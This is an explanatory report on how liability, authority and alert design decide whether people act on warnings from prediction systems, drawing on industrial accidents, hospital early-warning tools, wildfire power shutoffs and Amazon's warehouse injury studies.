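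The directive would help an injured worker or neighbour, but not the company that owns the compressor, because only individuals can claim, and not for property used exclusively for work. The company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the cost of a wrecked machine. A missed failure doesn't by itself prove a defect, because every prediction model misses some failures. An injured worker would need to show, for example, that the model missed far more failures than its supplier had led users to expect.

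The directive also limits a supplier's ability to shift blame onto the supervisor. If a defect contributed to an injury, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the victim, though the supplier may try to recover part of the money from the supervisor's employer. If a manager ignored a sound warning from the model, the supplier owes nothing for the software, and the victim has to rely on national law to sue the manager's employer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025.

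### Does liability cause too many stops or too few?

In medicine, researchers worry mainly about too much caution. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher quoted by Penn State, says liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, so patients undergo extra tests that everyone pays for. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen whose written rules create a similar incentive. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm, but if the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and outside experts review how to divide the liability.

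This worry is plausible, but Baird's remark is an interpretation, and the mock-jury experiments didn't measure what radiologists do. The worry also fits a hospital better than a plant, because a radiologist doesn't pay for an extra scan, while a manager who stops the compressor misses his own production target. The manager would rarely pay damages himself after a failure, so the company's liability affects his personal break-even probability only if the company passes some of it on to him through his bonus or the threat of dismissal.

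Liability can raise or lower the company's own break-even probability. Suppose that half of the $20 million loss is harm to outsiders. If they always recover it in full, the break-even probability is 2%. If they win only half the time, the company expects to bear $15 million, and the probability rises to about 2.7%. Insurance raises it further. If outsiders always recovered in full and a jury added $20 million in punitive damages for ignoring the warning, it would fall to 1%, and the company would make some stops that cost more than they saved.

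Even with liability for ignoring warnings, plant managers will therefore probably stop production too rarely unless their employer or a prosecutor holds them personally responsible. The threat of punitive damages could make head office too cautious. Head office could also avoid a damaging record by setting the model to send fewer warnings, which is cheaper than stopping more often. A court might call that wilful blindness, but only if there was an accident and somebody found the old setting.

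## What accident investigations found about warnings and the power to stop

After an oil platform fire, the loss of a space shuttle, two crashes of the same type of airliner and a train derailment, investigators examined why nobody had acted on the warnings in time. The warnings came from distress calls and visible flames at the platform, film of the shuttle's launch, a statistical risk estimate for the airliner and temperature sensors beside the railway track, and none came from a modern AI system.

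### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. It shared an oil pipeline to shore with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump that handled liquid separated from the gas stopped and would not restart. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, all three platforms would have had to shut down without a working pump, so the night shift had a strong reason to start the spare.

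The day shift had removed a safety valve from the spare pump's pipework and covered the opening with a metal plate. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that the permit recording this was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade rather than by location. The operators apparently knew only about other maintenance on the pump that had not yet begun. Investigators believe that the operators started the pump and that liquid escaped around the plate. The first explosion came at about 22:00, and 167 people died in the disaster.

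A control room operator on Piper Alpha pressed the emergency stop straight after the explosion. But a valve on the platform's oil export line apparently failed to close tightly, and oil from the neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, flowed back into the fire. Tartan began to shut down oil production only at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson say that the burning oil heated the gas pipelines until they burst, and that stopping the flow sooner would probably have made a difference.

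Each platform had a manager who could have ordered a shutdown. British law had required such a manager since 1971, after an inquiry into the loss of an earlier rig called for an "unquestioned authority" on board. Stopping would have been cheap compared with the disaster, which cost about £2 billion. Even a platform producing as much as Piper Alpha, about 125,000 barrels a day, would have lost only about 5,200 barrels in an hour, worth about $80,000 at the 1988 price of roughly $15 a barrel. That oil could still have been extracted and sold later.

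Accounts of the delay differ. Macleod and Richardson blame the loss of communications with Piper Alpha. Human Factors 101 says the crews could see the fire but did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore, and The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, also reports that they didn't believe they had the authority. Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* attributes the delay to company pressure to keep producing. These explanations are compatible, since a manager who can't reach the burning platform and expects trouble for stopping needlessly has two reasons to wait for head office.

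Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, put more weight on preparation. In a passage that Human Factors 101 quotes, he called the managers of Claymore and Tartan "ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform" connected to their own. He thought joint training would have avoided much of the delay and indecision. On Piper Alpha itself, the manager appeared to be in shock and never ordered an evacuation, while men waited in the accommodation block for instructions.

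An earlier shutdown might still have come too late. The first gas pipeline burst at about 22:20, and Macleod and Richardson consider the platform doomed from then on. To prevent the burst, the two managers would have had to shut down within 20 minutes, with little information. They could have done so only if they had already decided that a fire on Piper Alpha was reason enough to shut down.

The inquiry also led the British government to transfer responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw production, to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no role in promoting production. The department had inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988, and Cullen found that its conclusions contrasted strikingly with the evidence he heard (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

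### Columbia, 2003

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its *Report* (2003), traced three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The Defense Department had begun to respond when the chair of the mission management team, which ran the flight, had the request cancelled. She had checked with other managers and found no formal requirement for the pictures, but she hadn't asked the engineers assessing the damage. One of those engineers, Rodney Rocha,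 drafted an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible but never sent it. He later told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

A computer model called Crater also predicted that the foam could have cut through the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. But it had been calibrated on much smaller debris, so its past errors were a poor guide to this strike. The foam had in fact hit a panel on the wing's leading edge. When investigators later fired a similar piece at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

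Taking the pictures would have used some crew time, because the astronauts might have had to turn the shuttle. Acting on them could have been far more disruptive, since a rescue would have put another crew at risk from the same foam problem and upset the schedule for building the International Space Station. In a study for the board, NASA concluded that the crew could have stretched their supplies until about 15 February, and that a second shuttle, Atlantis, might have been ready to launch from 10 February. The study shows that a rescue was conceivable, but it does not show that one would have worked.

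The board criticised managers mainly for reversing the burden of proof. Engineers usually had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, and managers denied them the pictures that might have proved it. The people weighing the engineers' requests were also responsible for keeping the programme on schedule.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. It would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The board also wanted pictures of every shuttle in orbit to be a standard requirement, which would spare engineers from having to justify a request during a flight.

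In NASA's first version of technical authority, in 2005, the agency's chief engineer delegated authority to named engineers. From 2006, NASA moved to a broader system with separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, none of them funded by the programmes they check. Programme managers still run the schedule and budget. But if a decision leaves a risk to human safety, the relevant technical authority must agree, the people who will take the risk must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. Anyone who disagrees can appeal up the chain as far as NASA's administrator.

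In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another area of foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would create schedule pressure later. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though that is little evidence of whether Griffin was right. The officials could object openly, as Rocha had not felt able to do, but someone responsible for the schedule still made the final decision.

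### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, while Boeing worked on new software.

An FAA risk analysis dated 3 December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 in 100 crews responded correctly. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor reading, and 157 people died.

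The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades of flying by a projected fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, or one crash every two or three years. Only about 350 aircraft were in service, so at the same rate per aircraft, the chance of a crash in the next six months was between 1% and 2%. If regulators value each life at $10 million, roughly the US government's figure at the time, the expected loss of life from a crash like the second one was worth about $15 million to $30 million. Grounding the fleet for six months would have cost airlines and Boeing far more.

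So the FAA's choice could pass a simple cost-loss test if its estimate was right, but its estimate of the probability of another crash was weak. The MAX had entered service in May 2017, and the first crash came after roughly 250,000 flights. The growing fleet would make that many again in about five months, so at the same rate there would be about one more crash before the following spring. One accident is thin evidence for a rate, and the FAA had some reason to think that new instructions would help. But its much lower figure assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react quickly amid several alarms, and the Lion Air crash had just called that assumption into doubt.

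The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), criticised the FAA for letting the aircraft continue to fly after the agency's own analysis. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that same day that it had found no basis for a grounding, then grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. It had waited for evidence of a common cause, while the Chinese and European regulators stopped the aircraft until a common cause could be ruled out. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing around $20 billion, though much of that paid for repairing the design and certification rather than for the stoppage itself.

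The committee also heard from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX. In June 2018 he had warned that rushed work and exhausted staff were creating safety risks, and he asked the head of the 737 programme to halt the line. Pierson testified that he mentioned military units that had stopped work over lesser concerns, and that the programme head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept the line running. It disputed any link between factory conditions and the crashes, and the official accident reports focused on MCAS, its design and the crews' response. Halting the line might have been prudent, but it would not have corrected the MCAS software.

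### East Palestine, 2023

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. The train had passed three detectors that measured how much hotter its bearings were than the outside air.

| Detector | Reading for the failing bearing | What the company's rules required of the crew |
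|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem, about 10 miles further on | 103°F | Nothing |
| East Palestine, about 20 miles further on | 253°F | Stop the train |

Norfolk Southern required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170°F hotter than the outside air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference exceeded 200°F. The crew responded to the alarm at East Palestine, but the train derailed as they were stopping it. They could have stopped earlier if they had known about the Salem reading, but it had produced only a low-priority alert for the company staff in Atlanta who monitored the detectors. An inspection at Salem would probably have delayed this train and some of those behind it for an hour or two. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay residents and businesses $600 million to settle claims over the derailment, besides its other costs.

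In its final report on the derailment (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that such detectors are likely to show misleadingly low temperatures for a failing bearing. The low readings, the company's procedures and the distance between detectors left the crew without adequate warning. Norfolk Southern had responded to earlier criticism by saying that its detectors worked as designed and that its alarm threshold was among the lowest in the industry. Even if both statements are true, the threshold can still be too high for a sensor that reads low. An alarm rule based on the temperature trend might have worked better, because the bearing had warmed by 65°F between the first two detectors.

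ProPublica reported in February 2023 that Norfolk Southern's rules let monitoring staff far from a train tell its crew to disregard alerts. According to a union official it quoted, the company had told another crew in October 2022 to keep going despite an overheating wheel, and that train derailed in Sandusky, Ohio. There is no sign that anyone told the East Palestine crew to ignore an alarm.

Three days after the derailment, responders vented and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because the railway's contractors feared that a chemical reaction would make the cars explode. The local fire chief had formal authority over the decision and gave the order. He said that he had 13 minutes to decide. Nobody told him that the chemical's manufacturer doubted the reaction was happening. The contractors held much of the real authority because they controlled what he knew. The NTSB concluded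 that the burn had been unnecessary, while Norfolk Southern maintained that it had been the only way to avoid an uncontrolled explosion.

### Three reasons why nobody stopped

A justified stop may not happen because nobody has the authority to order it, because the person with that authority doesn't use it, or because that person considers the warning and misjudges it.

In each of these cases, someone had the authority to act, whether by stopping production on Tartan and Claymore, ordering pictures of Columbia, grounding the MAX or halting the train. But the people most worried often lacked that authority. Rocha couldn't order pictures, and Pierson couldn't halt a production line. Rules that let any worker stop a dangerous job, such as the US offshore rules, would help someone in Pierson's position more than someone in Rocha's, because Rocha needed information before he could know whether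 there was a danger.

The managers of Tartan and Claymore are the clearest examples of people who had the authority to stop production but didn't use it in time. Each was formally in charge, so a new rule saying that he could stop would have repeated what the law already implied. If he thought he needed permission from shore, he needed practice in stopping production and a reason to believe that his employer would support him.

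NASA's shuttle managers misjudged the danger in 2003 when they believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the wing. The FAA probably also misjudged the danger when it believed that pilots could cope for a few months. Giving the same people more power would have changed nothing. An independent authority helps in such a case only if its members judge the danger differently, and they may have no better evidence.

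At East Palestine, the misjudgement was in the rule itself, a 170°F threshold set long before that evening, which allowed a bearing at 103°F to keep rolling. Setting triggers in advance protects a decision from the pressure of the moment, but any mistake in the threshold then applies to every train.

More than one of these failures can occur in the same accident, and they are often hard to tell apart. A manager who waits may doubt his authority, fear his employer or think the danger is small, and afterwards he may not remember which of these was the reason.

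### What hindsight and selection hide

Accident investigators already know the outcome when they judge a warning. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn the outcome of an event rate that outcome as more predictable than people who don't, and hardly notice that the knowledge has influenced them. An engineer's worried email looks very different after the shuttle has broken up. Before the accident it was one of many messages, and others may have expressed similar worries about things that turned out to be harmless.

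The Columbia board found that foam had come off the shuttle's tank on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. The shuttle came home from every one of those missions before Columbia's last. Managers took this as evidence that foam was a maintenance problem, which was a mistake, since a run of safe landings is weak evidence about a rare disaster. But a rule to treat every loss of foam as an emergency would have disrupted most missions. The board could say that managers should have taken pictures, because getting them required little effort, but it would have had much more trouble saying which flights justified launching a rescue.

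Investigating only failures distorts the picture further. Suppose a company's compressors produce 1,000 warnings, each with a 5% chance of a failure, and supervisors ignore them all. About 50 machines fail. Investigators who examine only these failures will find that someone ignored a warning before each one. They won't see the 950 or so ignored warnings that weren't followed by a failure, so ignoring a warning will look disastrous every time. If the supervisors instead stop the machine at every warning, there are no failures and probably no investigation, so nobody counts the 950 or so needless stops either.

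The accident files therefore can't establish how often people should stop. In the compressor example, a stop costs $0.4 million and stopping is right for all 1,000 warnings. If a stop cost $2 million, the break-even probability would be 10% and carrying on would be right for all of them. The 50 investigation reports would be the same in both cases. Judging whether Norfolk Southern should have stopped trains at 103°F requires knowing how many sound bearings reach that temperature, and the wreck at East Palestine doesn't show that.

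Needless precautions sometimes attract scrutiny when they cause harm, as the burning of the vinyl chloride did. Another example comes from Piper Alpha, where staff routinely switched the fire pumps to manual while divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not suck in a diver. Macleod and Richardson note that other platforms did this only when divers were close to the intakes. On the night of the fire the pumps were on manual, and smoke and flames kept the crew from reaching them.

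## Prediction systems in use: hospitals, power lines and warehouses

Accident files leave out warnings that were not followed by an accident, but organisations that use a warning system every day can count all its alerts and record how staff responded to each. Hospitals publish the most detailed records of this kind. Their production targets are seldom quotas, but a doctor who responds to a warning leaves other patients waiting, and the response may take up a scarce intensive care bed.

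### Sepsis Watch: a nurse calls and a physician decides

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Treatment works best early, but no single test confirms the condition. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke University Hospital in North Carolina develops sepsis, and about one in ten of those dies in hospital.

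An earlier warning system at Duke alerted the nurse caring for the patient. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), an anthropological study, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of its alerts. When Duke launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, the predictions therefore went to someone else. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe the path from alert to treatment:

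1. A deep-learning model estimates every patient's risk of sepsis each hour from vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and medical history. Separate software checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis.
2. A nurse on the rapid response team, which helps patients who suddenly get worse anywhere in the hospital, sees the results on a tablet. A red card means high risk, and a black card means that the patient meets the criteria.
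3. The nurse reads the patient's record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient.
4. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.
5. If the physician agrees, the nurse checks that emergency staff complete the recommended tests and drugs within three and six hours, and calls again if something is missing.

Duke's clinical leaders set the alert threshold by balancing the share of alerts that were correct against the number that one nurse could handle, and settled on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. They did not compare the harm of a missed case with the burden of a needless call. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and seven more were at high risk, out of roughly 200 visits. A limit based on staffing makes sense, because an alert doesn't help if nobody has time to follow it up. But it also means that a second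 nurse on duty could justify a lower threshold, even though the danger to patients would be the same.

A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders approved changes to the system and received weekly figures on alerts and completed treatments. In one early change, nurses began phoning the bedside nurse directly about unfinished treatment instead of relaying the message through the nurse who ran patient intake.

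### The work of getting a warning across

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for two years and found that it disrupted the usual relations between doctors and nurses. Attending physicians are normally in charge of evaluating patients (PS News, 2023), but here a nurse received the prediction first. According to Data & Society, which published the study, the nurses did most of the work of repairing these relations. They had to manage the professional hierarchy and perform emotional labour to communicate risk scores to doctors, and this work often went unnoticed.

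Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. Some nurses saved up several patients for one call, avoided phoning near a shift change, and mentioned a detail from the record to show they had read it. One nurse did not argue if a physician wasn't worried: "They are the physician. They're the ones that know the patient." The physicians kept both formal and real authority over treatment, and the nurses could influence them only by choosing when and how to call.

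One physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. The model uses doctors' orders as evidence of sepsis, so nurses sometimes called about cases the physician already suspected. Nurses were uneasy about raising an alarm on little information and sometimes waited for more results before phoning, which used up some of the time gained by the early prediction. Some physicians also worried about lawsuits if they declined to treat. Duke later stopped requiring the call for patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

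The 2020 account contains no evidence that patients did better. It reports only that, before the launch, 50.9% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics and two tracked tests within three hours. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, mistakenly presents some of the account's baseline figures as improvements. According to a copy of its registration on MedPath, the later evaluation covered 32,003 patients in a single group. It can therefore compare results before and after the launch, but it cannot compare patients treated with the system to similar patients treated without it at the same time.

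A before-and-after study of another sepsis model, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, found that deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points in two emergency departments. Nurses reported passing on their concern to a doctor or other provider in only about 55% of cases, and patients in those cases received antibiotics sooner. In the other cases, nurses did not report that the warning had reached anyone who could prescribe.

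### A joint review at Stanford

At Stanford Hospital, software from Epic, a supplier of medical record systems, scores each ward patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician together, so neither has to persuade the other to look. The alert calls for them to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but they don't have to change the treatment.

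When Stanford tested the threshold, about one in five alerts came before a real deterioration, and the alerts caught about one in five deteriorations. These results would be weak grounds for a risky treatment, but a meeting takes only a few minutes.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with those who just reached it, using about 960 patients within seven points of the threshold. A patient who scores 64.8 hardly differs from one who scores 65.2, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the meeting. At the threshold, the share of patients who needed the rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8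 to 20.1). Before the launch, when the software calculated scores without showing them to staff, outcomes did not differ significantly at 65.

The result is fragile, because the interval began to include zero when Gallo and colleagues included patients more than nine points from the threshold. They found no significant effect on deaths, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Staff also decide whether to call the rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care. A nurse and physician who have just reviewed a patient together may feel less need to call for help, which would improve the figures even if the patient was no better.

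### A score that summons the emergency team

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, software calls the emergency team without anyone's approval. When a ward nurse records vital signs, the software uses simple arithmetic, not AI, to calculate a score from blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. If the score is 7 or more, the software texts the team, whose intensive care doctors should reach the bedside within 10 minutes and then decide on treatment. Ward staff can see the score but don't receive the alert.

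*Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2021) found that the median time from the first abnormal sign to the team's activation fell from 60 minutes to 34 after the hospital introduced automatic alerts in 2016. Nurses had always been allowed to call the team, but doctors had made almost all the calls. Na and colleagues infer that nurses had been telling a junior doctor, who examined the patient before deciding whether to call, and the automatic alert skips that step.

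*Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* (Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues, 2017) reports on focus groups with 34 doctors and nurses at an Australian hospital, which suggest why people hesitate. The hospital's protocol set out when to call for more senior help, but nurses said that junior doctors put off calling because they feared looking inept. At night, the juniors also feared angering specialists they might disturb unnecessarily. Like the platform managers at Tartan and Claymore, they were reluctant to use the authority they had.

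In Seoul, deaths among patients with scores of 7 or more fell from 38.5% to 27.2%, but this is weaker evidence than the faster response. Before 2016, the study included these patients only if someone had been worried enough to call the team. Afterwards, the software called for nearly everyone with that score, so the second group probably included milder cases. The share of visits that ended with only advice rose from 13.4% to 37.5%, which is consistent with milder cases but also with the team arriving before patients became very ill. The hospital also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders from the automatic calls. Na and colleagues still found lower odds of death after adjusting for several differences between the groups, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

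### When a nurse's worry is enough

A score based on vital signs misses trouble that a nurse notices before those signs change. At Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo, a nurse can call the rapid response team simply because she is worried. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 calls from 2021 and 2022 in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*.

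| Reason for the call | Calls | Patients moved to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% |
| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 1,797 | 37% |
| Worry only | 1,263 | 40% |

Of the calls based on worry alone, 77% led to medication, so few seem to have been trivial. Six hours before the call, patients in each group scored on average between 2 and 3 on a scale much like the one Samsung Medical Center uses. At that point, an automatic threshold of 7 would have triggered a call to the team for hardly any of them.

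Despite the title, Gentil and colleagues accept that their data can't show that worry improved outcomes. Worried nurses may have called early enough to keep patients out of intensive care, or their patients may have been less ill to begin with. The study also has no data on nurses who were worried but didn't call. Still, the results support letting staff call for help based on their own judgement as well as on a score, just as the compressor's operator should be able to stop it when she hears a knock.

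Staff judgement can also prevent a harmful response to a warning, since a needless treatment, unlike a needless stop at the compressor, can injure the person it was meant to protect. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital. She was on dialysis, so extra fluid could have been dangerous. According to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces the article, the alert reportedly prompted staff to start giving her intravenous fluids, and a clinician stepped in.

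### Randomised trials and weaker comparisons

Most of these studies compare different periods, or patients whom staff chose to treat differently. Random assignment avoids the bias that such comparisons can introduce. The largest recent trial tested CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration from how nurses keep records. Worried nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more comments. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, explains that the software treats these patterns as a warning.

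Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported the results in 2025. Their trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or carry on as usual, and covered about 60,900 hospital stays. In units with the system, the risk of death was about 36% lower and stays were about 11% shorter, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more frequent. Fewer transfers, which counted as a success at Stanford and São Paulo, are therefore not always a good sign, because a transfer can save the patient.

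*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. In the first, with 598 patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the second, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

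Another 2026 study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has a larger apparent effect but a weaker design. Its software flagged 2,906 ward patients, and staff were free to ignore the alerts. They reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients within 24 hours. Of these patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest, or roughly 15 people against 31. But staff chose which patients to reassess, and their reasons may have affected the outcome. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond might also have counted as untreated, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

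*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test of such a system, a planned trial that will introduce the software in stages, in random order, at several South Korean hospitals. The lead author works for VUNO, a medical AI company.

These trials test whether a warning system helps, but not who should have the power to act on it. A hospital could study the second question by letting nurses on some randomly chosen wards start treatment after a warning and requiring a physician's approval on the others.

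### Cutting the power before a fire

Electricity companies in California use predictions of dry, powerful winds to decide when to cut off power, even though their customers still want it. These winds can break a line or throw a branch onto it, and the sparks can start a fire that destroys a town. The companies can prevent this by switching off lines before the wind arrives, which is called a public safety power shutoff.

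The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the companies, rejected a shut-off plan from San Diego Gas & Electric in 2009 because the company hadn't shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to customers. The commission accepted, though, that the company could cut power in an emergency. It later set conditions for the company's shut-offs, and in 2018 it extended the rules to the other large private utilities. The utilities may shut off power only as a last resort, but they don't need permission each time.

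Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, forecasts wind, humidity and the dryness of vegetation across its territory. One model estimates the probability that wind will cause a line to start a fire. A second estimates the probability that a fire starting there would become catastrophic. PG&E multiplies the two and considers shutting off power if the result is above a threshold and the weather also meets minimum conditions, such as humidity below about 30% and sustained winds of around 20 mph. It also considers nearby trees and overdue repairs, and simulates how a fire would spread.

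Southern California Edison has published wind thresholds for its circuits. They generally start at sustained winds of 31 mph or gusts of 46 mph, or lower in areas where weaker winds are already unusual. Where the company has replaced bare wires with insulated ones, which are less likely to start a fire, the thresholds rise to about 40 mph for sustained winds and 58 mph for gusts.

When a threshold is crossed, a person still has to decide whether to switch off the lines. At PG&E, a senior executive known as the officer in charge gives the order from the emergency centre. At Southern California Edison, an incident commander decides. Meteorologists and engineers advise both. Before the lines are switched back on, crews have to inspect them for damage once the wind has dropped.

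Those inspections provide some evidence of what a shut-off prevented. After a large shut-off in early October 2019, PG&E reported more than 100 cases of wind damage or other hazards on the lines it had switched off. Some could have started fires if the power had been on, but nobody knows how many would have, or how far the fires would have spread.

### Who pays for a shut-off

The same shut-off affected more than 700,000 homes and businesses, and another later that month affected more than 900,000. Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford, estimated that the first could cost customers as much as $2.5 billion. Without power, people can't run medical equipment or pump water from wells. During the second shut-off, more than half of the mobile phone sites in Marin County stopped working, which made it harder to warn people about fires.

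One man who depended on oxygen died minutes after the power went off in the first shut-off. The autopsy attributed his death to heart disease, so this doesn't prove the shut-off killed him. Deaths from a power cut are generally harder to count than deaths from a fire because many of the people at risk are already ill.

A utility has an incentive to cut power too readily, whereas a plant manager may have an incentive to keep an unsafe compressor running. California courts can make a utility pay for property that its lines burn even if it wasn't careless, while its customers bear most of the cost of a power cut. In an invented example, a shut-off costs $50 million in total, including $1 million for the utility, and a fire would cost the utility $2 billion. Cutting the power is worthwhile for everyone together if the risk of fire is above 2.5% (50 / 2,000), but for the utility it is worthwhile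 above 0.05% (1 / 2,000). At a 1% risk, the utility would gain by cutting the power, although the cut would cost $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. A state wildfire fund now covers part of the bill for utilities that acted prudently, which weakens this incentive but doesn't reverse it.

The commission reviews shut-offs afterwards, and a utility must report within ten business days of restoring power and explain why it acted. In June 2021, the commission found that the three large private utilities had failed to weigh the harm to the public properly in their shut-offs of late 2019. California normally lets utilities recover revenue from lost sales through later bills, but the commission ordered them to forgo that revenue for future shut-offs until they improved. This moved a little of the cost of a shut-off back to the companies. In September 2021 it also penalised PG&E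 $106 million over the 2019 shut-offs, $86 million of which the company had already credited to customers. Among other failures, PG&E had given about 50,000 customers no advance notice.

PG&E's shut-off programme hasn't prevented every major fire. In November 2018, the company warned customers in part of Butte County of a possible shut-off but didn't go ahead. One of its transmission lines then started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The shut-off might not have prevented the fire, because the programme didn't cover that type of line at the time. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to local lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line on, and that line started the Kincade Fire. The thresholds for shutting off transmission lines are higher, partly because these lines are sturdier and partly because switching one off can black out places far from the danger. An officer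 who follows the thresholds may therefore leave the most dangerous line on.

### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

Researchers at Amazon made predictions about the pace of work. In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with workers, and describes two company studies. Both estimated how the risk of injury changed with working conditions across many people, not whether a particular worker would get hurt on a particular day.

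The first, Project Soteria, began in 2020. Its team studied two changes Amazon had made during the pandemic, when it temporarily stopped disciplining workers for slow work and gave them more time off. According to the committee, the team found that both changes were associated with fewer injuries and recommended making them permanent. Senior leaders declined, partly because they were concerned about the effect on deliveries.

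The second, Project Elderwand, examined workers who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. It found that the risk of back injury rose with the number of items a worker picked in a shift. The researchers calculated an upper limit and proposed extra breaks to keep workers below it. The committee says that Amazon considered the likely effect on "customer experience" and did not adopt the proposal.

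Amazon said the committee's report was factually wrong and combined outdated documents with unverifiable anecdotes. The company said a second internal team had reviewed Soteria's analysis and found it unsound. It also denied using fixed quotas and said its rate of recordable injuries had fallen by 28% since 2019. It cited a 2024 ruling in which a judge in Washington State rejected the state's claim that the pace of work at several Amazon warehouses was hazardous. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses had over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon objected that this average includes many small warehouses that aren't comparable with its own.

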